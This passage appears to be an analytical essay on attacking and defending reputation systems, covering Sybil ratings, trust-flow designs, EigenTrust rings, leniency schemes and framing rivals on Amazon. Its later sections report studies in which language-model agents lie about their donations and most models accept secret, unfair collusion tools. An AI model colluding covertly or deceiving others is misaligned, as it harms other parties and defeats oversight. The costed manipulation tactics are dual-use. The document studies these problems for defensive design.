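If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, bringing the average below *t* takes more than *n*(*m* − *t*)/*t* zeros. The agent with 1,552 ratings would need 663 zeros to fall below 70. This attack is much harder if every zero has to come from a different person. With free accounts, submitting 663 ratings would cost $1.79 at the median price on Base.

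Attackers can also raise scores this way. With ratings capped at 100, Xiong and colleagues found that between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer perfect ratings to reach an average of 90. Agents had only two to seven ratings on average, so a few new ones made a large difference.

A median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is harder to move than an average. Statisticians compare ways of combining data by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker has to control to move the result as far as they like. The breakdown point is one half for a median but essentially zero for an average when ratings have no limits, because a single rating can then move the average any distance, however many honest ratings there are.

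Suppose the ten honest ratings are all exactly 95. Nine zeros leave the median at 95, and a tenth lowers it to 47.5, halfway between 0 and 95. The attacker now needs ten accounts instead of four to get below 70. On Base, this raises the cost of the attack from about 1.1 cents to 2.7 cents. It would be a serious obstacle if each account required a passport.

A median score also hides honest complaints from a minority of customers. A seller who cheats four customers out of ten can keep a perfect median if the other six give top ratings.

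Like a median, a limit on ratings per account is vulnerable to an attacker with many accounts. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. A limit would stop this, but the reviewer could spread the ratings over 1,181 accounts. Xiong and colleagues recommend a shared limit for all accounts funded from the same source. This would force attackers to fund their accounts from separate sources, but it would also reduce the influence of unrelated people who share a funding source.

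### Identity checks and deposits

Identity checks address the cause of the problem. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, provided that the authority gives each person only one identity. A person with one verified account can still lie, but can't repeat the lie from other accounts.

The main drawback of tying identities to real people is the loss of privacy. Friedman and Resnick note that support groups for people with AIDS could not function if members had to worry about acquaintances discovering their condition. They propose certificates that don't reveal who someone is but guarantee that each person gets only one per community. A person could use different names in a chess club and a support group but could not return to either under a new name. Someone still has to check people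 before issuing the certificates, and it isn't obvious what "one per person" should mean when one company runs thousands of software agents.

A designer could instead charge for each identity. If every reviewer had to pay a $1 deposit, the four zeros in the earlier example would cost $4 up front instead of about a cent. But if deposits are refunded, an attacker can reuse the same dollar for the next account, just as one laptop can solve Douceur's puzzles one after another. A nonrefundable fee avoids this, but few honest customers would pay a dollar to review a service that cost them a few cents, so the fee might leave only reviewers with a strong motive.

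Friedman and Resnick note a similar problem with entry fees for whole communities. The fee keeps out people who would gain only a little from joining, although the money isn't wasted, since somebody else receives it.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the cost of influencing a score should grow with the value the score controls. One way to do this is to weight reviewers by how much they have paid for services, but the system would have to verify the payments itself. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that declared a proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence, because nobody checks the proofs.

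### Trust that flows through a network

Some systems are designed on the assumption that attackers will create fake accounts, and they limit what those accounts can achieve together. They model trust as flowing through links between accounts, like water through pipes, and each link has a limited capacity. Suppose honest members have extended two links to an attacker's accounts, and each link has a capacity of 10. At most 20 units of trust can reach the attacker, whether it has two accounts or 2,000, because all the trust has to pass through those two links. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes how SumUp uses this principle to limit the influence of votes. An attacker can then gain more influence only by getting honest members to extend more trust.

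### Anduin and the cost of reaching the top

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds the network out of payments, so nobody has to write reviews. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service, and another customer of that service has also paid an image generator. The image generator then gets a score from the first buyer's point of view, which depends on how much the first buyer paid the translation service and how much the other customer paid each service.

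A fake customer could pay the attacker's own image generator any amount, since the money returns to the attacker. But the fake customer also has to pay the translation service, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score cannot exceed the amount it has paid to such outside services, however many fake customers it creates.

The test used real payment records from x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. For 813 buyers who later paid a service that was new to them, it measured how often each rule ranked that service first. It also measured how much an attacker would have to spend to put its own service at the top of the buyers' lists.

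| Ranking rule | Ranked the buyer's next service first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Count customers who share a service with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting shared customers did, but taking first place cost 23 times as much under Anduin. That cost, $8,259, is about 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent. Counting all customers looks safest in the table only because the most popular service was so far ahead of the others. Deceiving only the buyer who had spent the most would cost $291 under Anduin and $1.86 under the rule that counts shared customers.

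These figures are for an attacker who doesn't own any service that the buyer already uses. If the buyer had once paid $10 for a harmless service owned by the attacker, fake customers could make their payments to that service, and the attacker would keep the money. In the best-performing version of Anduin, each extra fake customer could then add up to $10 to the score of the attacker's other service for little more than transaction fees. A stricter version prevents this by capping each score at the buyer's own past spending, but it ranked the right service first for only about 5% of buyers. The attack also costs less overall if the attacker can use or resell the services it pays for.

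Newcomers lose the most, because a buyer who has never paid for anything gets no ratings, and a new service stays unrated until somebody who shares a service with the buyer pays for it. Anduin also has no way to record a complaint, which prevents both slander and honest warnings.

### AgentValve and the cost of complaints

AgentValve does accept complaints. It uses a network of trust to decide whether a payment may go ahead. To pay a seller $5, a buyer needs one or more chains of trust that lead to the seller and have $5 of spare capacity in total. The software reserves this capacity until the buyer reports how the purchase went. A good report frees the capacity and adds $5 of direct trust from the buyer to the seller, while a bad report permanently removes the reserved capacity from every link in those chains.

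Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to test networks. This did not change the total amount that honest buyers could have at risk at one time. Under a rule that counted positive reports, that amount would have grown 10,000-fold.

An attacker can also buy from honest sellers and complain falsely, which destroys trust between honest members. It first has to earn their trust by paying for things. Zhang and colleagues prove that if chains can have up to 16 links, the attacker can destroy at most $15 of trust capacity for every dollar it pays to honest members. On a network based on real Ethereum payments, the attackers they tested destroyed at most $3.60 per dollar on average. The attacker's real cost could be lower than these ratios suggest, since it receives what it paid for and might also get a refund.

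A new seller pays a non-refundable fee of $5 and receives $5 of trust from one of the network's "TrustRoots", participants whom the designers assume to be honest. This arrangement makes paying dues explicit and brings back a small version of the central authority that Douceur considered necessary. New buyers can make their first purchase through a TrustRoot without paying a fee.

Established members can also have trouble making payments. On the Ethereum-based network, 44% of sampled payments were larger than the available trust could support, and even the most generous settings tested allowed only half of the payments. Denser simulated networks allowed nearly all of them. The simplest payment would cost 4 to 21 cents to process on Ethereum, whereas the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. A cheaper blockchain would reduce this cost.

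AgentValve limits how much buyers can have at risk at one time, but not how much they can lose in total. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the software treats the silence as a neutral report and frees the capacity, so the seller can cheat someone else.

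## Sanction rings

A sanction ring is a group of separate parties who agree to punish outsiders and shield one another. For example, five restaurant owners could agree to leave one-star reviews for a new competitor and praise one another's food. Requiring a passport for every account would stop one person from filing fifty complaints, but it wouldn't detect a ring, because each review comes from a real person with a single account.

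A ring is vulnerable to defection by its members. Each owner runs a separate restaurant and may do better by leaving, cheating the others or reporting them, whereas one person's Sybil identities all serve the same interest.

### What keeps members in

Suppose the ring brings each owner $20 a month in extra business, and writing the promised reviews takes $5 worth of effort a month. An owner who stops writing keeps the full $20 until the others notice. If they notice within a month and expel the owner, the owner saves $5 but loses $15 for every month the ring would have continued. If they take a year to notice, the owner saves $60, which might tempt someone who plans to sell the restaurant soon. The ring can make cheating less attractive by turning its one-star reviews on former members.

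Research on cartels supports this. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, report that collusion is easier when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, when the gains are large, and when newcomers have trouble entering the market. For a cartel to be stable, its members must be able to detect cheating by each other and punish it credibly, and outside monitoring must stay weak.

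These conditions limit a ring's size. An attacker with fake accounts can go from five accounts to five hundred without telling anyone, but each new ring member is another person who might reveal the scheme and may want a share of the gains.

A public signal helps rings police themselves. If a site shows who wrote each review, every owner can check that the others have kept their promises. Open bidding creates a similar problem for auctioneers because cartel members can spot a defector at once. Idowu and colleagues note that competition authorities often recommend sealed bids for this reason, since a member can then undercut the cartel's price and win the contract before the others find out. A review site could hide reviewers' names from the public, but then outsiders couldn't spot suspicious patterns either, as readers did when they exposed Cait Corrain's fake Goodreads accounts by comparing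 what each had posted.

### How a closed group gains weight in EigenTrust

Mutual praise is worth more in systems that give extra weight to members with good reputations. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) designed a well-known system of this kind, EigenTrust, for file-sharing networks, where some members passed off junk as the file that others had asked for. The basic calculation has four steps:

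1. Each member *i* counts its good downloads from member *j* and subtracts the bad ones. A negative total becomes zero.
2. Member *i* divides each total by the sum of its totals. The result, *c*(*i*, *j*), is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*.
3. All members start with equal weight, and each passes its weight on to others in these shares.
4. The system repeats the third step until the weights settle. A member's final weight is its reputation.

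In a hypothetical network of ten members, two members, X and Y, form a ring by giving all their trust to each other. They behave well often enough that the other eight give them 5% of their trust. In every round, the ring receives 5% of the others' weight and passes none back. Its share of the total weight rises from 20% at the start to 24% after one round, 52% after ten and 94% after fifty, and eventually approaches 100%.

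EigenTrust limits this by naming some pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders, and sending a fixed fraction *a* of all weight to them in every round:

new weight of *j* = (1 − *a*) × (sum over *i* of *c*(*i*, *j*) × weight of *i*) + *a* × *p*(*j*)

Here *p*(*j*) is *j*'s share of the weight reserved for pre-trusted members, and it is zero for everybody else. If neither X nor Y is pre-trusted, the ring's share *R* settles where the weight it loses each round equals the weight it gains:

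*R* = 0.05(1 − *a*) / (*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*))

| Fraction *a* sent to pre-trusted members | X and Y trust only each other | X and Y trust only outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 2.4% |

With *a* at 0.1, closing the ring multiplies its weight by about seven. Raising *a* to 0.5 reduces this to a factor of two, but half of all weight then goes directly to the pre-trusted members in every round. Honest members who have never dealt with the pre-trusted members will tend to have low reputations.

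Larger values of *a* also make recruiting a pre-trusted member more rewarding. If X is one of five pre-trusted members, the ring's share doubles from 17% to 33% when *a* is 0.2, and rises fivefold from 4.8% to 24% when *a* is 0.5.

The ring can't use EigenTrust itself to push an outsider's score below zero, because a false complaint at worst removes the trust the accuser would have given. But if a platform uses these weights to decide whose complaints to believe, two members with 31% of the weight could outvote several honest witnesses.

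### Two liars among language-model agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could resist a small ring without relying on pre-trusted members. Their framework, ALIGN, lets agents built on language models gossip in public. In the main game, agents meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up 1 point so that the other, the recipient, gains 5. The recipient then posts a message to the whole group about what the donor did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

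Nine agents play 36 rounds, with one meeting per round. No pair meets twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour and benefits only if others hear about the donation. Without gossip, agents using the four reasoning models never donated. With gossip, they donated between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain donations among agents that care enough about the future. Let *c* be the cost of a donation, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *γ* the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. If agents alternate between giving and receiving, a donor who always cooperates can expect a total of:

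−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + … = (*γb* − *c*) / (1 − *γ*²)

A donor who refuses gets nothing now and nothing later, because everyone will hear about the refusal. Donating is therefore worthwhile if *γ* is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 in this game. The main experiments set *γ* to 0.99. The proof assumes that recipients tell the truth. It also assumes that donors never again help anyone who has been reported as a defector even once, so a single lie would permanently cut off help to an honest agent.

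*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* describes a test with two attackers that praised each other, falsely criticised everyone else and never donated. With most of the eight language models tested, ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The ordinary agents compared public messages with one another and with their own experience, gave little weight to the false criticism, and donated less to the attackers as reports of their refusals accumulated.

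Since no pair meets twice, an agent that has caught an attacker can't use that knowledge in a later meeting with the attacker, but it can use it to judge gossip. If Max refused to help Luke, and Jack has praised Max's generosity, Luke has reason to doubt what Jack says about others.

Some models did worse than others, and a related test suggests which ones may have trouble with conflicting reports. In that test, donors could post their own account, true or false, of what they had done alongside the recipient's message.

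| Model | Donations, recipient's message only | Donations, donor also reports | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
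| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |

In groups running the last three models, donors often refused to help and then claimed to have helped. This lowered their own earnings in the long run. The test doesn't separate a model's willingness to lie from its ability to spot lies, because every agent in a group used the same model. Each figure also averages only five runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

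Replacing the messages with a single positive or negative signal made several models cooperate less, even when all the agents knew what the signal meant. For example, Qwen3's donations fell from 69% to 36%. A ring may therefore do more damage on a site that shows only ratings, because ratings give readers less to check.

### Larger rings and agents without experience

Two attackers are too few to dominate the gossip in a group of nine. Each agent meets the other eight once, and only a recipient can report on a donor. If ordinary agents always donate to one another and report truthfully, an honest donor gets a false report only when the recipient belongs to the ring. An attacker gets false praise only when it meets an accomplice. This gives the following average shares of favourable reports:

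| Attackers among nine agents | Favourable reports about an honest agent | Favourable reports about an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 50% |

With two attackers, an agent could tell the groups apart by counting the reports. With five, the attackers look better than the honest agents, so an agent that relies on the count will help the attackers. An agent could still notice that the gossip contradicts its own experience, but it receives a donation or a refusal from only four of the eight other agents.

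These calculations depend on each meeting producing only one report, a rule that most review sites lack. If attackers could comment on anybody at any time, two of them could post more messages than the other seven agents combined. Zhu and colleagues' attackers were also easy to catch because they never donated. If a ring's members treated most people well and cheated only occasionally, fewer honest agents would witness the cheating, and their reports would seem to contradict the majority.

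People have even less experience to go on outside the laboratory. Someone who buys from four of a website's 10,000 sellers learns very little about who lies in reviews, and a newcomer knows nothing, so both have to rely on other people's opinions.

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) describe learning agents that each rate the others between −1 and 1 from what they see, then average their ratings with those of their neighbours. Averaging helped honest agents to cooperate, but it gives every neighbour's opinion equal weight. Suppose an agent rates another at −1 for cheating it, and two neighbouring ring members report a rating of 1 for the cheat. The agent's opinion of the cheat becomes +0.33, which is favourable. A small ring that gathered around one agent could dominate its local average in this way, although averaging over the whole population would dilute the ring's reports.

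Agents in a gossip system could recognise a ring from good evidence and still fail to exclude it. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports a similar failure among language models playing a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Some players promised to cooperate and then didn't. Over 720 trials with six families of models, the other players detected the betrayal within one round, yet a substantial fraction kept cooperating.

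### Would AI agents join a ring?

Whereas Zhu and colleagues programmed their attackers to collude, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let language models choose whether to collude. In each four-player game, they offered one player either a private communication channel or secret strategic advice to share with a partner of its choice. They described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The alliance formed only if both players accepted, and neither faced an explicit penalty for refusing.

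Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer was worded neutrally, with no mention of unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the advice 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. A ring could therefore recruit such models by describing itself as a partnership.

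Agents that accepted the secret advice sometimes failed to find a willing partner. GPT-4.1 always accepted it but chose Claude 97% of the time, and Claude refused, so only 3% of these offers led to an alliance. In real life, a poorly chosen recruit might also report the invitation.

In one of the two games, Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and make claims about them that may be false. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge faces a greater risk of elimination. The secret advice was for allies not to challenge each other, even when they suspected a bluff, and to challenge the other players instead. Allies who follow this advice form a small sanction ring, since they use accusations only against outsiders.

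The other game was a text version of Cleanup, which resembles Vinitsky and colleagues' pollution game. Players can freeze a neighbour for five steps in a 30-step game. Allies could coordinate these attacks and never freeze each other. If onlookers learned norms from the freezes, as the DeepMind agents do from zaps, they might conclude that the victims had done something wrong.

Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small models. When the tools worked as offered, allies coordinated against the other players, which created lasting gaps in scores and made rewards less equal. The full games used only three random seeds, so the high acceptance rates are better established than the amount of harm.

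An instruction to maximise points accounts for some of the acceptances. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel. All eight open-weight models responded the same way with or without the instruction. Claude's refusals are also weaker evidence of a concern for fairness than they appear, because it refused strategic tools that were openly available to all players on equal terms. Qwen always accepted those tools.

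### Bribing voters who earn more by agreeing

An attacker who can't find committed allies may be able to buy votes cheaply. According to Zhu and colleagues' proof, a recipient's future earnings in their model of honest gossip don't depend on what it reports, so it neither gains nor loses by lying. Even a tiny bribe would make lying profitable.

Some systems try to solve this by paying jurors to judge disputes and rewarding those who side with the majority. The idea is that the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. If jurors expect the others to vote honestly, each does best by voting honestly too.

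Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described an attack on systems that reward people for voting with the majority in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). P is that reward, and epsilon is a small extra amount. The attacker promises to pay P plus epsilon to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses.

Imagine 101 jurors deciding whether a seller cheated a customer. Jurors in the majority get $10 each, and the rest get nothing. The seller is innocent, but a rival promises $11 to each juror who votes "guilty" if the majority votes "not guilty":

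| | Most others vote "not guilty" | Most others vote "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes "not guilty" | $10 | $0 |
| Juror votes "guilty" | $11 from the rival | $10 |

Each juror earns more by voting "guilty", whatever the others do. If all the jurors vote for the higher payoff, they convict the seller, and the rival pays nothing because the bribe was due only if "guilty" lost. The jurors don't need to know or trust one another, so the attack forms a temporary ring of strangers.

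The jurors must believe that the rival would pay. If at least 51 jurors vote honestly regardless of the money, the attack fails and the rival owes $11 to everyone who took the bribe. At most 50 jurors can be in the minority, so a deposit of $550 in a smart contract that pays out automatically would cover every case. Jurors might also refuse the bribe because a wrong verdict could destroy confidence in a system that provides them with future income. This is more likely to restrain regular jurors than people who plan to vote once. An attacker who can deal with each juror in secret might still persuade each one that the others have already agreed.

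Vinitsky and colleagues' agents also earn a bonus for agreeing with the group, but an attacker that could change their classifiers' predictions wouldn't have to bribe the agents.

### Leniency for members who confess

Competition authorities can turn ring members against one another by offering immunity to the first cartel member who confesses and provides evidence, and smaller reductions in fines to those who follow. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission, which fined the cartel €2.93 billion in 2016. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated.

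The policy works by making members suspicious of each other. Suppose two sellers run a ring that is worth another $300 to each. The platform has a 20% chance of discovering it on its own and would fine each seller $1,000. If neither confesses, each expects to gain 300 − 0.2 × 1,000 = $100, so they stay quiet.

Now let the first to confess go free while the other pays the full $1,000. Let *r* be the probability that the other seller is about to confess, and assume that if both do, each is equally likely to be first:

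- Staying quiet is worth 100(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*.
- Confessing is worth 0 × (1 − *r*) − 500*r*.

A seller does better by confessing once *r* exceeds one-sixth. A seller may therefore confess just because the other seller seems a little nervous, even though both would be better off staying quiet.

Idowu and colleagues propose giving AI agents the same choice. An agent that left a ring and handed over the relevant logs would escape punishment, and earlier confessions would be rewarded more than later ones. Platforms could also run agents to report collusion. But leniency only motivates an agent that has something to lose. Developers can easily copy or restart an agent, so a ring member that expected to return under a new identity would have little reason to confess.

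The same offer can reward lies. A seller could confess to a ring that never existed and name a rival as its leader, or a real member could add an innocent competitor to the list. An ordinary accuser may look like a rival with a grudge, but someone who confesses is easier to believe because they seem to be admitting something embarrassing. Full immunity removes most of the harm of that admission. If getting the rival banned is worth $400, a false confession is profitable at any chance of success.

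The platform could keep a $100 fine for everyone who confesses. Lying would then be profitable only if the chance of success were above 25%. But the fine would also discourage real members, who would stay quiet until *r* reached 31% instead of 17%. Leniency strong enough to break up a suspicious ring quickly also attracts liars.

The platform can ease this trade-off by requiring evidence that the confessor couldn't easily have made up. Records of payments between members or messages agreeing on a target would be useful, particularly if the platform has its own copies. Matching reviews are much weaker evidence, because a seller can praise a rival for months without the rival's consent and then present the praise as proof that they colluded.

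## Provoking sanctions against a rival

A platform's own records are hard to forge, but an agent can sometimes get a rival sanctioned by causing the events they record. The reported event really happened, so a moderator who checks the report will find it accurate. The moderator would also need to know who caused the event, and the records often don't show that.

Baiting leads to a real violation. Amazon forbids sellers to settle with a buyer who threatens them with a one-star rating, according to *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (2026), a report by the marketing trade site PPC Land. A rival could pose as a customer and make such a threat, hoping the seller gives in and breaks the rule. PPC Land describes buyers who make these threats to get refunds, but doesn't link them to rivals. Onlookers who saw a baited seller penalized would learn a real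 rule, but they might overestimate how often the seller breaks it unprompted.

Sometimes someone plants evidence against a target who has done nothing wrong. In other cases, the accuser hides their own part in a dispute. For example, a buyer who ignored all the courier's calls can truthfully report that a parcel never arrived.

### Fake praise for a competitor

In August 2018, Zac Plansky found that a rifle scope he sold on Amazon had received 16 five-star reviews overnight. The scope normally got about one a day, and many of the new reviews described a different scope. *Dirty dealing in the $175 billion Amazon Marketplace* (Dzieza, 2018) reports that Plansky told Amazon about the reviews and that most of them disappeared within days. Two weeks later, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews, shut down his listings and froze his funds.

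The evidence that someone framed Plansky is circumstantial but fairly strong. He reported the reviews himself, and a seller buying praise would presumably want it to describe the right product. A consultant told Dzieza that she had seen the trick before. In a passage quoted by The Big Picture (2018), Dzieza writes that sellers had found it more effective to buy fake reviews for competitors than for themselves, "the more obviously fraudulent the better". The competitor might lose its account, and the attacker could move up in search results.

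Amazon could easily confirm that the reviews were fake and praised Plansky's product, but this didn't show who had bought them. Newser's *Forget the Police, Amazon Court Is the One to Fear*, a summary of Dzieza's report, describes an appeals process in which Amazon expected sellers to confess instead of blaming a rival. Amazon rejected Plansky's appeal. An innocent seller in this position has a reason to confess falsely, and the platform may then count the case as a confirmed violation.

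Dzieza also observes, in an extract published by Longreads (2019), that sellers quickly turn Amazon's efforts against misconduct into weapons against one another. This can weaken the evidence of guilt over time. Suppose that every month, 90 sellers buy obviously fake praise for themselves and 10 buy it for a rival. A platform that suspends everyone who receives such praise is right 90% of the time. If the suspensions deter most of the cheats but other sellers see that they can get a rival suspended this way, the numbers might change to 20 and 20. Half of the suspended sellers would then be innocent. The platform could treat obvious fakes as a sign of sabotage, but cheats would then have a reason to buy obvious fakes for themselves.

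### What Amazon has changed since

In October 2025, Amazon introduced Seller Challenge, an extra route of appeal for sellers in one of its account programmes. They can challenge three decisions every six months, but they have to lose an ordinary appeal first. Amazon promises to review each challenge within 48 hours. PPC Land found no sign that sellers can get protection during an attack.

Another change made some attacks harder to contest. Since July 2025, customers have been able to rate a seller without writing anything. Sellers can't use the standard appeal against a rating without text, and the alternative requires more evidence.

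Amazon's *Second joint lawsuit with Better Business Bureau targets fake review brokers* describes a July 2025 case against the operators of a website that sold five-star reviews and fake negative reviews of competitors. The page doesn't mention customers buying positive reviews for a rival to get the rival sanctioned. It would be hard for a broker to distinguish such a purchase from an ordinary order.

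A more recent, unconfirmed complaint came from an anonymous British seller, who wrote on Amazon's forum in about July 2026 that a competitor had used several buyer accounts to place orders, request refunds and leave one-star ratings. The seller said that the accounts then alleged the goods were counterfeit, and that Amazon suspended the seller's whole account. Amazon's representative said another possible explanation was that the seller lacked the brand's permission to sell its products. The representative also admitted to having "almost zero ability to assist with buyer related situations".

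If the seller's story is true, many of the damaging records were accurate, because the accounts did order goods and request refunds. Such attacks can succeed with few orders. Amazon may withdraw selling rights when more than 1% of a seller's orders lead to negative feedback, a guarantee claim or a card dispute, so five such orders would put a seller with 400 orders over that limit.

### Clicks and links

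Clicking on the advertisements that a rival's website displays can lead to a sanction against the rival. The website earns money from those clicks, so an advertising network may suspect its owner of generating them. Clicking on the rival's own advertisements wastes the rival's money if it pays for each click, but this isn't a sanction.

A third kind of sabotage exploits search rankings. Schneier on Security's *Fraudulent Tactics on Amazon Marketplace* (2018) quotes Dzieza's account of sellers who buy advertisements for a competitor's listing and aim them at people unlikely to want the product. The visitors are real but leave without buying, so the listing's sales per visit fall and Amazon's software moves it down the search results.

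Advertising companies have spent two decades building ways to detect invalid traffic and refund advertisers, as PPC Land points out. Google, for example, says it tries to filter out invalid clicks before charging for them. Merchants on Amazon have no comparable compensation for sales lost to sabotage.

Spam links raise a similar problem for search engines, which treat a link to a website partly as a recommendation. In 2012, Google began demoting many sites that appeared to have bought or manufactured links, which gave site owners a reason to point spam links at their rivals. Later that year, it introduced a tool that lets owners disown unwanted links. In 2016, it said that its spam filter would discount spam instead of demoting the whole site. Site owners sometimes blame a rival's links when their sites fall in the rankings, but this is hard to confirm because the owner may have paid for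 the links, or the ranking may have changed for an unrelated reason.

Discounting a fake signal removes the reward for planting it on a rival, but it also spares people who buy fakes for themselves from punishment. Suppose that $200 worth of fake reviews brings a seller $1,000 in extra profit unless the platform detects them. If the platform only deletes the fakes it finds, buying them is profitable as long as it finds fewer than 80%. If it also imposes a suspension that costs the seller $5,000, buying them is profitable only if it finds fewer than about 13%. A platform that detects fakes reliably can therefore deter sellers from buying them by deletion alone. One that misses most of them will be tempted to add suspensions, which a saboteur can then trigger by planting fakes on a rival.

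### Colours and marks in the DeepMind games

The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' work also judge one another by signs that others can affect. The norm classifier learns from images of agents' colours, including the grey that suggests free-riding, without any record of how agents got those colours.

An agent in the berry game can make others more likely to turn grey, though it cannot repaint them directly. If *m* is the share of the field planted with the most common colour, a coloured agent that eats a berry turns grey with probability 1 − *m*. Vinitsky and colleagues added this rule to stop needless recolouring, and it makes an agent's appearance depend on what everyone else plants.

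Suppose 90% of the 384 sites are red, so an agent that eats has a 10% chance of turning grey. A saboteur that replants about 38 of the red sites in another colour lowers *m*, the red share, to 80% and doubles that chance to 20%. The saboteur takes on the colour it plants, which may attract punishment, but it can finish by planting one red berry to look like a loyal planter again. This tactic can't target one rival, and it slows the growth of red berries.

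Zaps let an attacker target a rival more precisely, because each one leaves a visible mark of disapproval on the agent it hits. In Köster and colleagues' experiment, only real offenders carried such a mark, but here any agent can be marked. If the others learn to zap marked agents more readily, one unjustified zap could prompt a second, and the target loses 10 points if the mark hasn't faded by then. Vinitsky and colleagues don't report whether agents learned to do this.

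False cues can make a good rule much less useful. Suppose agents zap grey agents at 10% of opportunities and coloured ones at 1%:

| | Share of time grey | Chance of a zap per opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 90% | 9.1% |
| Planter, without sabotage | 20% | 2.8% |
| Planter, with sabotage | 60% | 6.4% |

Planting lowers an agent's chance of being zapped by 6.3 percentage points without sabotage but only 2.7 points with it, so agents have much less reason to plant. The classifier might still predict zaps perfectly, because the other agents really are zapping grey ones, so the designers could not detect the problem from its accuracy.

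Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a future classifier could use short videos of what happened before each sanction to help agents learn other kinds of norms. These videos might also reveal who caused a misleading cue, but if they showed only what the punisher saw, they would miss anything that happened out of view.

### The griefing ratio

The griefing ratio is the harm done to the target divided by the attacker's cost. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, which calls it the "griefing factor", gives the example of a game in which Alice can give up $1 to stop Bob from receiving $2, a griefing ratio of 2.

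Provoked sanctions can have a much higher ratio of damage to spending because the platform does most of the damage. If a seller spends $80 on fake praise for a rival and the resulting suspension costs the rival $8,000, the ratio is 100. The attack is worthwhile if the attacker gains more than one cent for every dollar the rival loses. At a ratio of 2, the attacker would need to gain more than 50 cents.

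A designer can calculate the ratio without knowing why anyone would attack, which is useful when the motive might be a grudge or a bet placed elsewhere. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) treats the ratio as infinite when an attack costs nothing or makes money. The British seller's complaint might describe such a case. He believed the hostile buyers were forwarding his goods to the competitor's customers, which would have recovered some of the cost.

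### When silence and ignored messages look the same

The ratio comes from research on proof-of-stake blockchains, where participants called validators put down deposits and earn rewards for signing messages that help the network agree on its records. A message can be missing because the validator failed to send it or because the participant who compiles the records left it out, and the software detects the same gap in either case.

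Suppose the software fines the sender *a* dollars and the receiver *b* dollars whenever a message is missing. A sender who stays silent on purpose pays *a* and costs the receiver *b*, so the griefing ratio is *b*/*a*. A receiver who ignores the message has a ratio of *a*/*b*. The two ratios multiply to 1, so they can't both be below 1.

| Fine for sender | Fine for receiver | Ratio if the sender stays silent | Ratio if the receiver ignores the message |
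|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | 0 | Infinite |
| $10 | $2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| $10 | $10 | 1 | 1 |

Fining only the sender lets a hostile receiver impose $10 fines for free. Fining both equally makes an attacker pay as much as its victim, but an innocent party still pays $10 each time. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* finds the same reciprocal relationship in Ethereum, where a validator can publish a vote too late or a block producer can leave it out.

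### Making everyone pay

Buterin describes a scheme that reduces everyone's reward when messages go missing. Imagine 100 validators who would each earn $100 if all of them took part. If only 90% appear to take part, each of those earns $90 and the rest earn nothing. An attacker with 50 validators who blocks messages from 10 others causes these losses:

- The attacker's validators lose $10 each, or $500 in total.
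- The blocked validators lose $100 each, or $1,000 in total.
- The other 40 lose $10 each, or $400 in total.

The griefing ratio is 1,400/500, or 2.8. Without the shared penalty, the attack would cost the attacker nothing. But the shared penalty also makes innocent validators pay for accidents. If 10 validators lose their internet connection, the other 90 lose $10 each.

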